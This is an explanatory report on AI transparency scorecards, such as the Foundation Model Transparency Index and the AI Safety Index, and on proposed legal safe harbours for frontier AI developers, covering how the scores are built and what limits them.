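# Transparency indices and safe-harbour protections for frontier AI developers

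## What are transparency indices and safe harbours, and how are they connected?

A transparency index publishes scores of how much companies disclose, based on a fixed list of questions. In AI, researchers use such indices to compare what developers make public about their models, data, risks and safeguards. A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a party from liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions. *What Is a Safe Harbor?*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, gives an example from US copyright law, which limits the liability of online services for what their users do. Indices and safe harbours are connected because both can reward disclosure. An index gives higher scores to companies that disclose more, and several proposals would give legal protection to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, on condition that they disclose.

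An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would limit a developer's liability in exchange for transparency. To qualify, the developer would publish a safety and security protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report summarising the results of its risk tests. It would then be liable for a "critical harm" only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The bill lists topics that the protocol must cover, such as testing procedures and danger thresholds, but sets no minimum for how demanding the tests must be.

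Suppose someone uses a model to make a pathogen, and the families of those killed can show that the developer's published tests were much weaker than its competitors'. They might win under ordinary law, but that kind of carelessness would not be enough under the bill. OpenAI supported the bill, as Tolomia reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026). It has not become law. The last action on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page is the Senate's decision on 22 May 2026 to send it back to the Assignments Committee.

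### What developers disclose, and to whom

Most of the debate concerns four kinds of document. A system card, or model card, is released with a model and reports its capabilities, risk tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Illinois "protocol" is a safety framework. A training-data summary describes the material used to train the model. An incident report records something that went wrong, such as a model causing harm or behaving dangerously.

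These documents have different readers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the state governor's request, generally favours making them public, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm. Governments also read them, as buyers, rule-makers and enforcers. But the details of a vulnerability should first reach the people who can fix it, and a regulator can receive commercial secrets that a competitor should not see. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress that makes a similar division. According to the law firm Baker Botts's *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), safety plans and reports on new models would go to the public, while reports of major incidents would go to the Department of Commerce.

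Lawyers also read these documents. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, notes that such information can make it easier to bring a case, and that the companies defending one can also benefit from knowing more about which processes are defensible.

Disclosure can be voluntary, conditional or mandatory. If it is voluntary, a company that stays silent risks only its reputation. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a Stanford HAI article by the Foundation Model Transparency Index team, notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google published its Gemini 2.5 model card late, despite public commitments to release such documents. If disclosure is conditional, as under the Illinois safe harbour, a company may refuse but loses a legal benefit by doing so. A developer that thought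 a lawsuit unlikely might reasonably decide that the benefit was not worth the effort.

Mandatory disclosure penalises developers that refuse. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, *SB3312*, would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, with civil penalties for those that did not. It stalled on the same day as the safe-harbour bill. Other mandates are already law. California requires summaries of training data, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counts frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The European Union also has its own mandates. Nothing was settled at the US federal level in early December 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it still unclear after the midterm elections what shape Congress's work on AI would take.

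### The law that a safe harbour would change

Tort law lets people sue whoever wrongfully injured them, and it already applies to AI developers. The legal publication Lawfare explains that a company owes a general duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who never signed a contract with it. If a frontier developer carelessly develops, stores or releases a system, and it then injures someone or damages property, the developer may have to pay.

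Such a claim is usually for negligence, which is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. Fathom, an AI policy non-profit, stresses that risky conduct is not automatically negligent, since the law punishes only unreasonable risks. The law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *Built to Blame* that a claimant has to show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage.

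Breach is likely to be the hard part, because there is little case law on what a reasonable frontier developer does. Judges and juries therefore look for outside standards. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that courts may treat a voluntary framework, such as the AI risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, as evidence of reasonable practice even if no regulation requires it. A developer's own records matter as well. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* lists test records, monitoring logs and evidence of human oversight among the things that may help a company using AI show that it took reasonable care.

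In a US civil case, the claimant normally bears the burden of proof, which means showing that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. This is hard to do against an AI company, because the company holds most of the evidence about how it built and tested the model. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan wants courts to ease this burden by borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product law, which lets a court infer a fault from the way something failed, without proof of exactly what went wrong inside it.

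Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, gives the example of a neighbour whose dog slips through a fence and damages a car. The neighbour must pay, however good the fence was. American courts began applying strict liability to manufactured goods in the mid-twentieth century, so AI developers' liability depends heavily on whether a court treats a model as a product or a service. If it is a product, claimants can argue that its design was defective or its warnings inadequate, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* explains. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* recommends strict liability for a class of AI harms because victims would otherwise struggle to prove a breach of reasonable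 care.

A claimant who wins receives compensation for the loss. For conduct much worse than carelessness, a court may add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Many states cap these damages, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a proposal for certifying AI developers through private bodies. The proposal also stresses that few tort cases reach trial, since most are dismissed or settled. Only about half of the money that defendants pay goes to victims, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. A safe harbour would therefore have much of its effect before trial, by changing which claims judges dismiss and how much companies will pay to settle the others.

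Penalties from a regulator are separate from lawsuits. A state can fine a developer for failing to publish a required document even if nobody was hurt, and the fine does not compensate victims. A safe harbour may cover lawsuits, penalties or both. Headlines about "protection from liability" often omit which of these is covered.

### Four forms of protection

If someone uses a model to help sabotage a water system, the people who fall ill might sue the developer for negligence. A safe harbour could change their case in any of four ways, listed below from the strongest protection for the developer to the weakest.

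- Immunity: the claim fails even if the developer was careless, unless a listed exception applies, so a judge may end the case before a jury weighs the evidence of carelessness.
- Affirmative defence: the developer has to prove that it met the conditions of the safe harbour, and if it succeeds it wins despite having been careless.
- Rebuttable presumption: the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care, and the claimants lose unless they prove otherwise.
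- Reduced penalty: the developer can still lose but pays less, for instance because the statute rules out punitive damages.

These distinctions are less clear in practice. The Illinois bill is worded as an immunity, but it does not specify who must prove that the developer followed its protocol. If courts require the developer to prove this, the protection would work much like an affirmative defence. A presumption of reasonable care may also help a developer less than it seems to. Claimants in a negligence case already have to prove carelessness, so the benefit depends on how much extra evidence the statute requires from them. The presumption does little against a strict liability claim, which does not depend on whether the developer took care.

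*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses existing regimes outside AI as its model. Under these regimes, a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it can receive a lower penalty, or sometimes immunity, with exclusions for serious or bad-faith cases.

Proposals for AI immunity usually exclude recklessness, which roughly means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. They would still protect developers from claims of ordinary negligence, so victims would lose the right to recover damages from a developer that was careless but not reckless. In exchange, the public would get disclosure. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure the "carrot" and ordinary tort liability the "stick".

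Some immunities require no disclosure. Section 230, a 1996 US statute, generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, blame it for letting platforms become sources of disinformation and extremism, and urge lawmakers not to repeat the mistake with AI. They also report general agreement that the statute does not protect companies providing generative AI, which is one reason developers might want a new law.

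In this report, "safe harbour" means protection for AI developers, but in AI policy the term can also mean protection for outsiders who test AI models in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for protection for these testers, since companies' terms of service often forbid such testing and expose them to account bans or lawsuits.

### Disclosure, accuracy and care

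Any argument about these policies has to distinguish between what a company discloses, whether the disclosure is true, and whether the company is careful. A company can publish a long and accurate account of weak safeguards, run excellent tests and publish nothing, or publish claims that its own research contradicts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how, in 1954, tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements stressing uncertainty about smoking while privately funding research that reinforced the link to disease. Exposing the contradiction required access to the internal findings; counting the industry's publications would not have been enough.

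Transparency indices measure how much companies disclose. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) describes an index as a score built from many small "indicators", each a concrete question with a definite answer, such as whether the developer discloses the size of its model. It scored companies on publicly available information, so a low score cannot establish that a company is careless. The index's 2025 edition gave the developer xAI 14 points out of 100, partly because xAI shared nothing about its models' risks or what it did to reduce them, but the score did not measure how much xAI was doing in private.

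A safe harbour that depends on publication rests on a larger assumption, since it treats disclosure as a reason to excuse a possible lack of care. The Illinois bill slightly reduces this problem by requiring the developer to follow its protocol, but a developer could qualify without any outside check that it had done so. The California experts recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which third parties test what developers claim. Under the private-governance proposal, only developers that pass a yearly audit against a certifier's safety standards would receive protection. Federal legislators have a similar role in mind for independent verification organizations, which a government designates to assess developers or their systems. Such audits can test both the accuracy of a developer's claims and the care it takes, though their value depends on the auditor's independence and on the standard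 used.

Indices and safe harbours could also be linked more directly. A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, would give developers immunity for certain errors if, among other things, they publish a model card "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers". The bill names no index, but a court applying those words would have to compare companies' disclosures, as index-makers already do. A ranking created to embarrass secretive companies might then become evidence of who deserves protection from a lawsuit, which would give every developer a stronger motive to dispute the scoring or tailor its disclosures to it.

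Whether it is worth giving developers legal protection in exchange for disclosure depends on several questions of fact. The first is what the indices measure, and why scorecards of the same companies give different results. The second is how much disclosure the law already requires, since a safe harbour might reward developers for publishing what they have to publish anyway. The third is whether candour exposes a developer to lawsuits and, if so, whether protection would make it publish more or just take less care. The last is whether rankings, voluntary pledges or disclosure laws have ever changed how AI companies act, rather than only what they write down.

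## How does the Foundation Model Transparency Index score a developer?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company has made public, and the company gets one point for each yes. "Foundation model" is their term for a general-purpose model that can serve as the base for many products. The term covers frontier developers' models and many smaller ones.

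The group has published three editions since 2023. The latest came out in December 2025, and Bommasani and colleagues still presented it as current on the index's results page in late July 2026. It covers the models that companies considered their flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Companies responded to their provisional scores in August and September 2025.

### The 100 questions

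*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) divides its indicators into three domains, which roughly follow a model from what goes into building it to the people who use it.

- Upstream (34 indicators) covers the resources used to build the model. Twelve of these concern where the training data came from, and nine concern computing power, including the energy and water it consumed. The rest cover the contents and processing of the data, the training methods, the cost, and how the company organises its staff.
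- Model (30 indicators) covers the model itself and its release. This includes its architecture, who can get access to it, what it can do, which risks the developer considered and what it did about them.
- Downstream (36 indicators) covers use and effects, such as how many people use the model, what the company forbids them to do with it, how it enforces those rules, and how it handles problems after release.

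Each indicator has a name, a one-sentence question, notes on what would satisfy it, and an invented example of a good answer. Outside researchers and the index's advisory board reviewed the indicators in spring 2025.

The team rewrote most of the list for the 2025 edition. Fifty-five indicators are new, and only nine are unchanged. Some changes made points harder to earn. Under the old wording, a company could get credit for describing its model's capabilities in terms as vague as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. To get credit for reproducible tests, it has to publish the code and prompts. Other changes made points easier to earn. On several topics where companies had disclosed nothing, the team now asks only for the five largest items, such as the five largest sources of licensed data. The average score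 fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025 partly because the indicators changed.

### From 23 invitations to 13 scores

In late April 2025 the team wrote to 23 companies and asked each for a report addressing every indicator for its flagship model. Companies had four weeks, or up to six if they asked for an extension. Seven agreed: Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI, and two smaller firms that sell language models to businesses, AI21 Labs and Writer. The team publishes these reports, so a company can earn points for information it first discloses there.

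The team then picked six more companies that it considered too important to leave out, and researched them itself. These were Anthropic, xAI, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, the French developer Mistral, and the image-generation company Midjourney. The team used only official material, such as company websites, code repositories, model cards, papers and filings with regulators.

The index's team also built an AI agent on top of Claude 4 and had it search the same sources. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found on 8. It did best on downstream topics, where information is scattered across many web pages. It also returned much that only looked relevant, so people had to check everything. The team added the agent's relevant finds to the evidence for these six companies,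 but people decided every score. The comparison is slightly worrying for the index, since it suggests that a careful search by experts still overlooks a lot of what a company has published.

Ten companies were not scored, and Wan and colleagues explain why for nine of them. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply, and seven others, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined. One company said that it did not see itself as an AI developer, another that its team was too busy, and a third that this sort of transparency was not appropriate for companies with business customers. However, the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. A company can therefore avoid a bad score by declining, unless the team researches it anyway.

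Two members of the team independently scored each of the 13 companies on each indicator, which made 1,300 pairs of decisions. The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of these. In the other 138 cases, they discussed the disagreement, applied the written criteria and settled on a joint score with a written reason.

Every company, including those that had not written a report, then received its provisional scores and had a week to give a first response. Many argued their case in long email exchanges and video calls. On average, a company clarified, corrected or added to its disclosures on 18.9 indicators, which raised its score by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. After the companies made a last check, the team published the scores and the disclosures behind them in December.

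### What earns a point

A developer gets full credit for an indicator if its disclosure meets the criteria, and none otherwise. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2025) publishes a report for each company that explains the reasoning for each indicator.

The "Licensed data compensation" indicator, for example, covers what a developer pays for the data it licenses. Under the scoring notes, a developer can earn the point either by describing the payment structure or by stating that a contract forbids it from doing so. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows that IBM said it pays a licence fee to three suppliers, without giving the amounts, and that its contract with a fourth, Webhose, prohibits it from disclosing the terms. The scorers gave IBM the point, explaining that it had clearly stated the prohibition.

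A company also earns the point for an indicator that does not apply to it, if it says so. IBM stated that it does not train on its customers' data and that it acquired no new human-written data for the model. Those two statements earned it five points, because separate indicators cover the sources of customer data, the notice given to customers, the sources of human-written data, the instructions to the people who wrote it, and their pay and conditions. The rule is defensible because the alternative would penalise a company for not doing something. But it lets a company with a simpler way of building models earn several points with one sentence, while a company that employs thousands of data workers has to describe their wages and locations for the same credit.

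Similarly, a developer can earn a point for information it lacks by saying so and naming the party that has it. A developer that trains its model on a rented cluster, for example, may not know how much energy it used. This rule probably explains why Writer has full marks for usage data. One of the usage data indicators covers how much people use a company's flagship model, and Wan and colleagues report that no company gives detailed figures for this. Writer had told the team that it lacks this information because the businesses that deploy its models hold it.

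### The "Safe harbor" indicator

One of the new indicators, on safe harbours for researchers, is whether the developer discloses "its policy for legal action" against outside evaluators who do research in good faith.

The problem arises because testing a model for dangerous behaviour usually means asking it to behave dangerously. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent has to ask it, which can break the terms of service. Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), argued that the fear of a ban or a lawsuit deters useful research, and that companies' own access programmes are a poor substitute because they are not independent of the company. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

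Developers have been asked to make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which the company will not take legal action over good-faith safety research. The second is a technical safe harbour, under which it will not suspend researchers' accounts for that research. The second may matter more in practice, because a researcher who has lost access to a closed model cannot test it, even if they are safe from a lawsuit. Someone trying to make a nerve agent can also claim to be a researcher, so a workable promise has to depend on how the person behaves, for instance whether they report their findings to the company.

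The open letter of March 2024 made the same request. A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group that included software security specialists, made the idea part of a wider system. It proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, programmes at each developer to receive these reports, with legal protection for the people who send them, and a shared way to pass a report to everyone it affects. Software companies already run programmes of this kind for ordinary security bugs.

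The indicator turns part of this proposal into a yes-or-no question. It is one of seven indicators on monitoring after release, which include others on rewards for finding bugs and on reporting misuse. IBM earned all seven points, including this one, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none. The other eight companies earned between two and six, and those totals do not show which of them earned the "Safe harbor" point.

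The point also means less for a researcher than the name suggests, because it depends on whether the company discloses a policy. On the wording alone, a company that reserved the right to sue could earn it as well as one that promised not to. The wording doesn't mention account suspensions. A researcher would still have to read the policy. Several of the index's authors, including Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and Bommasani, also helped write the 2024 proposal. Companies can therefore score better by adopting the authors' policy ideas, though the same would be true of almost any index written by people who know the subject.

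### The 2025 results

The average score was 40.69. Wan and colleagues divide the companies into a top group of three that averages 78, a middle group of seven that averages 36, and a bottom group of three that averages 15.

| Company | Score | Group | Model weights | Main customers | Who wrote the report | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Top | Open | Businesses | Company | Signed |
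| Writer | 72 | Top | Closed | Businesses | Company | Signed |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Top | Open | Businesses | Company | Not signed |
| Anthropic | 46 | Middle | Closed | Both | Index team | Signed |
| Google | 41 | Middle | Closed | Both | Company | Signed |
| Amazon | 39 | Middle | Closed | Businesses | Company | Signed |
| OpenAI | 35 | Middle | Closed | Both | Company | Signed |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Middle | Open | Both | Index team | Not signed |
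| Meta | 31 | Middle | Open | Consumers | Company | Not signed |
| Alibaba | 26 | Middle | Open | Both | Index team | Not signed |
| Mistral | 18 | Bottom | Closed | Both | Index team | Signed |
| Midjourney | 14 | Bottom | Closed | Consumers | Index team | Not signed |
| xAI | 14 | Bottom | Closed | Both | Index team | Signed in part |

A model has open weights if anyone can download the numbers that make it work. The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

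Companies disclose least about their training data and computing power. They earned only 15% of the available points for the properties of their data, such as its size and mix of languages, 31% for where they got it, and 26% for computing power. They disclose nearly as little about what happens after release, earning 25% for usage data and 29% for the indicators on who uses the model and in which products. However, every company publishes its terms of use, a log of changes to the model, and a list of permitted and prohibited uses.

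The results on testing matter more for safety. Twelve of the 13 companies publish tests of what their model can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released it. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI publish evidence on how well their safeguards work, and no company gives outsiders the code and prompts to check that evidence. A high test score is weak evidence of ability if the model has already seen the questions, but no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports.

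Some companies gave reasons for their refusals. Anthropic replied on 27 indicators that the information was proprietary. Google declined on 30 and was more specific, arguing for example that figures for computing power, combined with details of the architecture and data, could help a competitor copy its methods or help an attacker. Wan and colleagues answer the security argument by noting that Anthropic and Google each earned the point for describing how they protect their model weights from theft, which suggests that this level of detail does little harm. That is a fair reply on security, but it doesn't address the argument about trade secrets. IBM and Writer do publish their computing figures, but they may have less to lose. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Wan and colleagues note that the developers of the models thought to use the most computing power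 are also the most secretive about it.

The table below gives averages for several groups, calculated from the scores above. The last column leaves out IBM because its score of 95 can greatly change a small group's average.

| Group | Companies | Average | Average without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 5 | 50.0 | 38.8 |
| Closed weights | 8 | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| Mainly business customers | 4 | 68.0 | 59.0 |
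| Both kinds of customer | 7 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| Mainly consumers | 2 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Wrote its own report | 7 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| Index team wrote the report | 6 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Signed the EU Code, fully or in part | 8 | 45.0 | 37.9 |
| Did not sign | 5 | 33.8 | 33.8 |

Excluding IBM removes most of the gap in scores between open and closed developers, and most of the gap between companies that signed the EU Code and those that did not. Wan and colleagues do not credit the Code with raising scores, because it came out partway through their work. They also stress that open weights do not guarantee transparency, since Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all release their weights but score 32 or less.

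Companies that mainly serve businesses still score higher than the rest. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business which builds on a model takes on some of its risks, and so wants to know what went into it. This is plausible, but all four of these companies also wrote their own reports, which raises scores for other reasons. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports, the four that serve businesses average 68, while Google, Meta and OpenAI average 36. The six companies that the team researched, none of which mainly serves businesses, average 25. Amazon is an exception, since it serves businesses and wrote its own report but scored 39. Both factors seem to matter, and the type of customer seems to matter more, but with 13 companies this is only suggestive.

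### Why the biggest developers sit in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that works on the safety of frontier AI. Between them, they rank fourth to seventh and ninth. (One passage of the paper gives scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.) Microsoft is also a member but declined to take part.

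Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies share an incentive to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have none to earn a high one. A very low ranking might attract bad press or lawmakers' attention, while a very high one would require disclosing information about data and computing power that competitors could use, and few ordinary customers would notice the difference. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

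The developers' disclosures are similar, except for Meta's. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic did not, for its bug bounty programme and its policy on deleting user data. Amazon and Google match on 82. Meta matches each of the other four on fewer than 70.

I̶t is harder to show that a wish to avoid the bottom explains this.

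DeepSeek and Alibaba are in the middle group too, and neither belongs to the Forum. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year, which would be surprising if the company were anxious about its ranking. Wan and colleagues also observe that Forum members guard the details of how they build their models but have the staff to write detailed policies on use and model behaviour. They therefore lose most of the upstream points and win many of the downstream ones, which may be enough to explain their middling totals even if nobody at these companies cares about the index.

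### How far to trust the scores

Every indicator counts equally, whether it concerns the water used in training or the level of risk at which a developer would refuse to release a model. Wan and colleagues give no argument for this choice. One possible worry is that the downstream domain has too much influence because it has the most indicators. This turns out not to matter. The published results imply that Anthropic earned 3 of the 34 upstream points, 17 of the 30 model points and 26 of the 36 downstream points, for a total of 46. If each domain counted for a third of the score, the result would be:

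(3/34 + 17/30 + 26/36) ÷ 3 × 100 = 45.9

If the index weighted its three domains equally, Meta's 7, 12 and 12 points would give it a score of 31.3 instead of 31. The domains are so close in size that equal weighting could not change any company's score by more than 3.4 points.

The choice of indicators within each domain matters much more. Twelve indicators cover data acquisition, but only ten cover the model's risks and its built-in safeguards. On those ten, IBM earned nine points, Anthropic and OpenAI earned seven each, and Writer earned four. Writer's total score was still 26 points higher than Anthropic's and 37 higher than OpenAI's. A reader mainly interested in how developers handle dangerous capabilities would get a rather different ranking from the same answers, and should probably use the topic scores and ignore the total.

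A second limitation is that the index gives points for disclosing a practice, whether the practice is good or bad. The sample answer for the indicator on data workers describes an imaginary contractor that pays people in Kenya 15,000 shillings a month, and an answer disclosing half that wage would also earn the point. This is deliberate, because the index is meant to measure what outsiders can find out, and a journalist or customer who learns of a bad practice can act on it. The indicators were tightened partly to exclude useless disclosures, but some still require less than their names imply. IBM has the point for "Data replicability" because the indicator has no requirements for data that a company developed internally, but some of the datasets IBM compiled itself are not public, so an outsider could not rebuild the full training set.

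The scorers also take companies at their word. IBM said it trained Granite 3.0 8B with 5.66 × 10²³ computing operations, which it calculated by multiplying 832,102 hours of processor time by the number of operations per hour. The multiplication is correct, but the published reason for awarding the point only restates the total, and there is no sign that anyone checked the hours. The figure is also for Granite 3.0, while Stanford CRFM lists IBM's model as Granite 3.3. The two may well share most of their training, but the entry does not explain the substitution.

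For companies it researched itself, the team excluded press reports and other outside sources because they might be biased or unconfirmed by the company. This keeps rumours out of the scores, but it also means a company would keep the point even if a newspaper investigation showed its statement to be false. The index can establish that a developer has made a claim, but not that the claim is true.

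Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not. Wan and colleagues suggest that a report lets a company publish facts nobody could otherwise have found, such as its organisation chart, and that companies that refuse to write one may also be more secretive in general. To separate these explanations, they looked at six indicators that require a company to have already released something publicly, such as its code or terms of use, so writing a report should make little difference. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The second group does seem to be more secretive, but this gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, so the reports themselves probably account for a good part of the overall difference.

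The Foundation Model Transparency Index acknowledges that a company's effort affects its score, and treats that effort as a reflection of how much priority the company gives to transparency. That seems reasonable for an index meant to persuade companies to publish more, but less so if a court used the scores to decide which developers deserve legal protection, as one might under the federal bill that compares a developer's model card with those of its peers. AI21 Labs gained 19 points between its provisional and final scores, and the outcome of a lawsuit should not depend on how diligently a company answered a university's emails.

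The results may also favour American companies. US developers average 43 points and the others 35.5, with most of the difference in the downstream domain. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that searches in English may have missed some material, and that a team based entirely in the United States may have written indicators with Western institutions in mind. A Chinese company, for example, might coordinate with its government in ways that the indicators do not cover. A Chinese speaker on the team made an additional search for Alibaba and DeepSeek, which addresses the language problem but not any bias in the indicators.

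Finally, some authors have ties to the companies. Kevin Klyman, a lead author, started a job at Google in October 2025, two months before publication. According to the paper, all the scores were final before then and he took no part afterwards. However, the paper's timeline shows the scores being finalised from September to December and does not give the date they became final. Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions, but Bommasani leads the index, so he was not an outside reviewer. Nothing in the results suggests that Google benefited. It scored 41, six points lower than the year before.

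The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM received the highest score in the index's history. The team discloses these partnerships and says they did not influence the results. It has also published IBM's answers with a reason for each point, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

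## How do other scorecards grade developers, and why do their rankings differ?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure, whereas the AI Safety Index has a panel of experts grade companies from A to F on how safely they behave. In a third scorecard, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, mark developers' published safety frameworks against a checklist drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

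### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, has published four editions of its index since November 2024. The latest, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026 and was still the newest edition listed on the institute's home page on 2 December 2026.

It covers nine companies. The institute used a public leaderboard called Arena to choose mainly developers of the most capable models, and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

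- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests that a company ran on its current flagship model, and whether outsiders took part.
- Current harms (9) covers results on safety benchmarks, users' privacy, serious incidents and military uses.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
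- Governance and accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers certain technical disclosures, voluntary commitments, incident reporting and lobbying.

An indicator here is a topic on which the institute's staff collect facts for the reviewers, not a yes-or-no question. The staff used company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June 2026. They also emailed each company a survey of 35 questions, many about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

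Seven outside experts then read the evidence. Each gave every company one letter grade per domain, grading only the domains that matched their expertise. They each decided how to weight the indicators. The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains to get an overall score.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
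|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
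| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The reviewers criticised even the best companies. No company had run a controlled experiment on how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Thresholds in the safety frameworks were rarely numerical, and four leading developers had weakened earlier pledges to pause. The reviewers found no explicit strategy for existential safety at any of the top three companies, which scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

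The letters can exaggerate small changes. The institute seems to round down, since Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to the C+ (2.3) it received. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+. Its fall to a C therefore reflects a change of 0.03 points. (One passage of the 2026 report still gives OpenAI a C+, but the main table has a C.)

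### What "information sharing" means here

The information-sharing grades mostly cover different things from the transparency index, although they look like its closest equivalent. Two of the ten indicators are technical. One covers the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model before a user types anything, and the other covers documents describing how the model should behave. Anthropic is the only company that publishes both. OpenAI publishes only the behaviour documents, and xAI has released some of its system prompts.

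Five more indicators cover voluntary steps, such as signing the EU Code of Practice or answering the institute's survey. One of the five is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Another indicator covers a company's lobbying on safety laws. Because of these indicators, a company could lose marks for its political positions even if it published everything about its models.

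None of the ten indicators covers training data, computing power or energy use, which account for at least 21 of the 100 points in the transparency index. A B+ for information sharing therefore doesn't reflect whether a developer discloses whose writing its model learned from.

### Rating safety frameworks against a checklist

SaferAI's rating method has changed a good deal. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes an early version that scored companies out of five and found none with strong risk management. By July 2025 the group was scoring frameworks on 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the method in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, where they score the 12 companies that had published a framework after promising to do so at the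 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

SaferAI's first ratings used every public document it could find. The 2025 study uses only the frameworks, partly because the old method favoured companies that publish a lot. A framework is also a commitment about the future, whereas a research paper may describe something a company tried once and then dropped.

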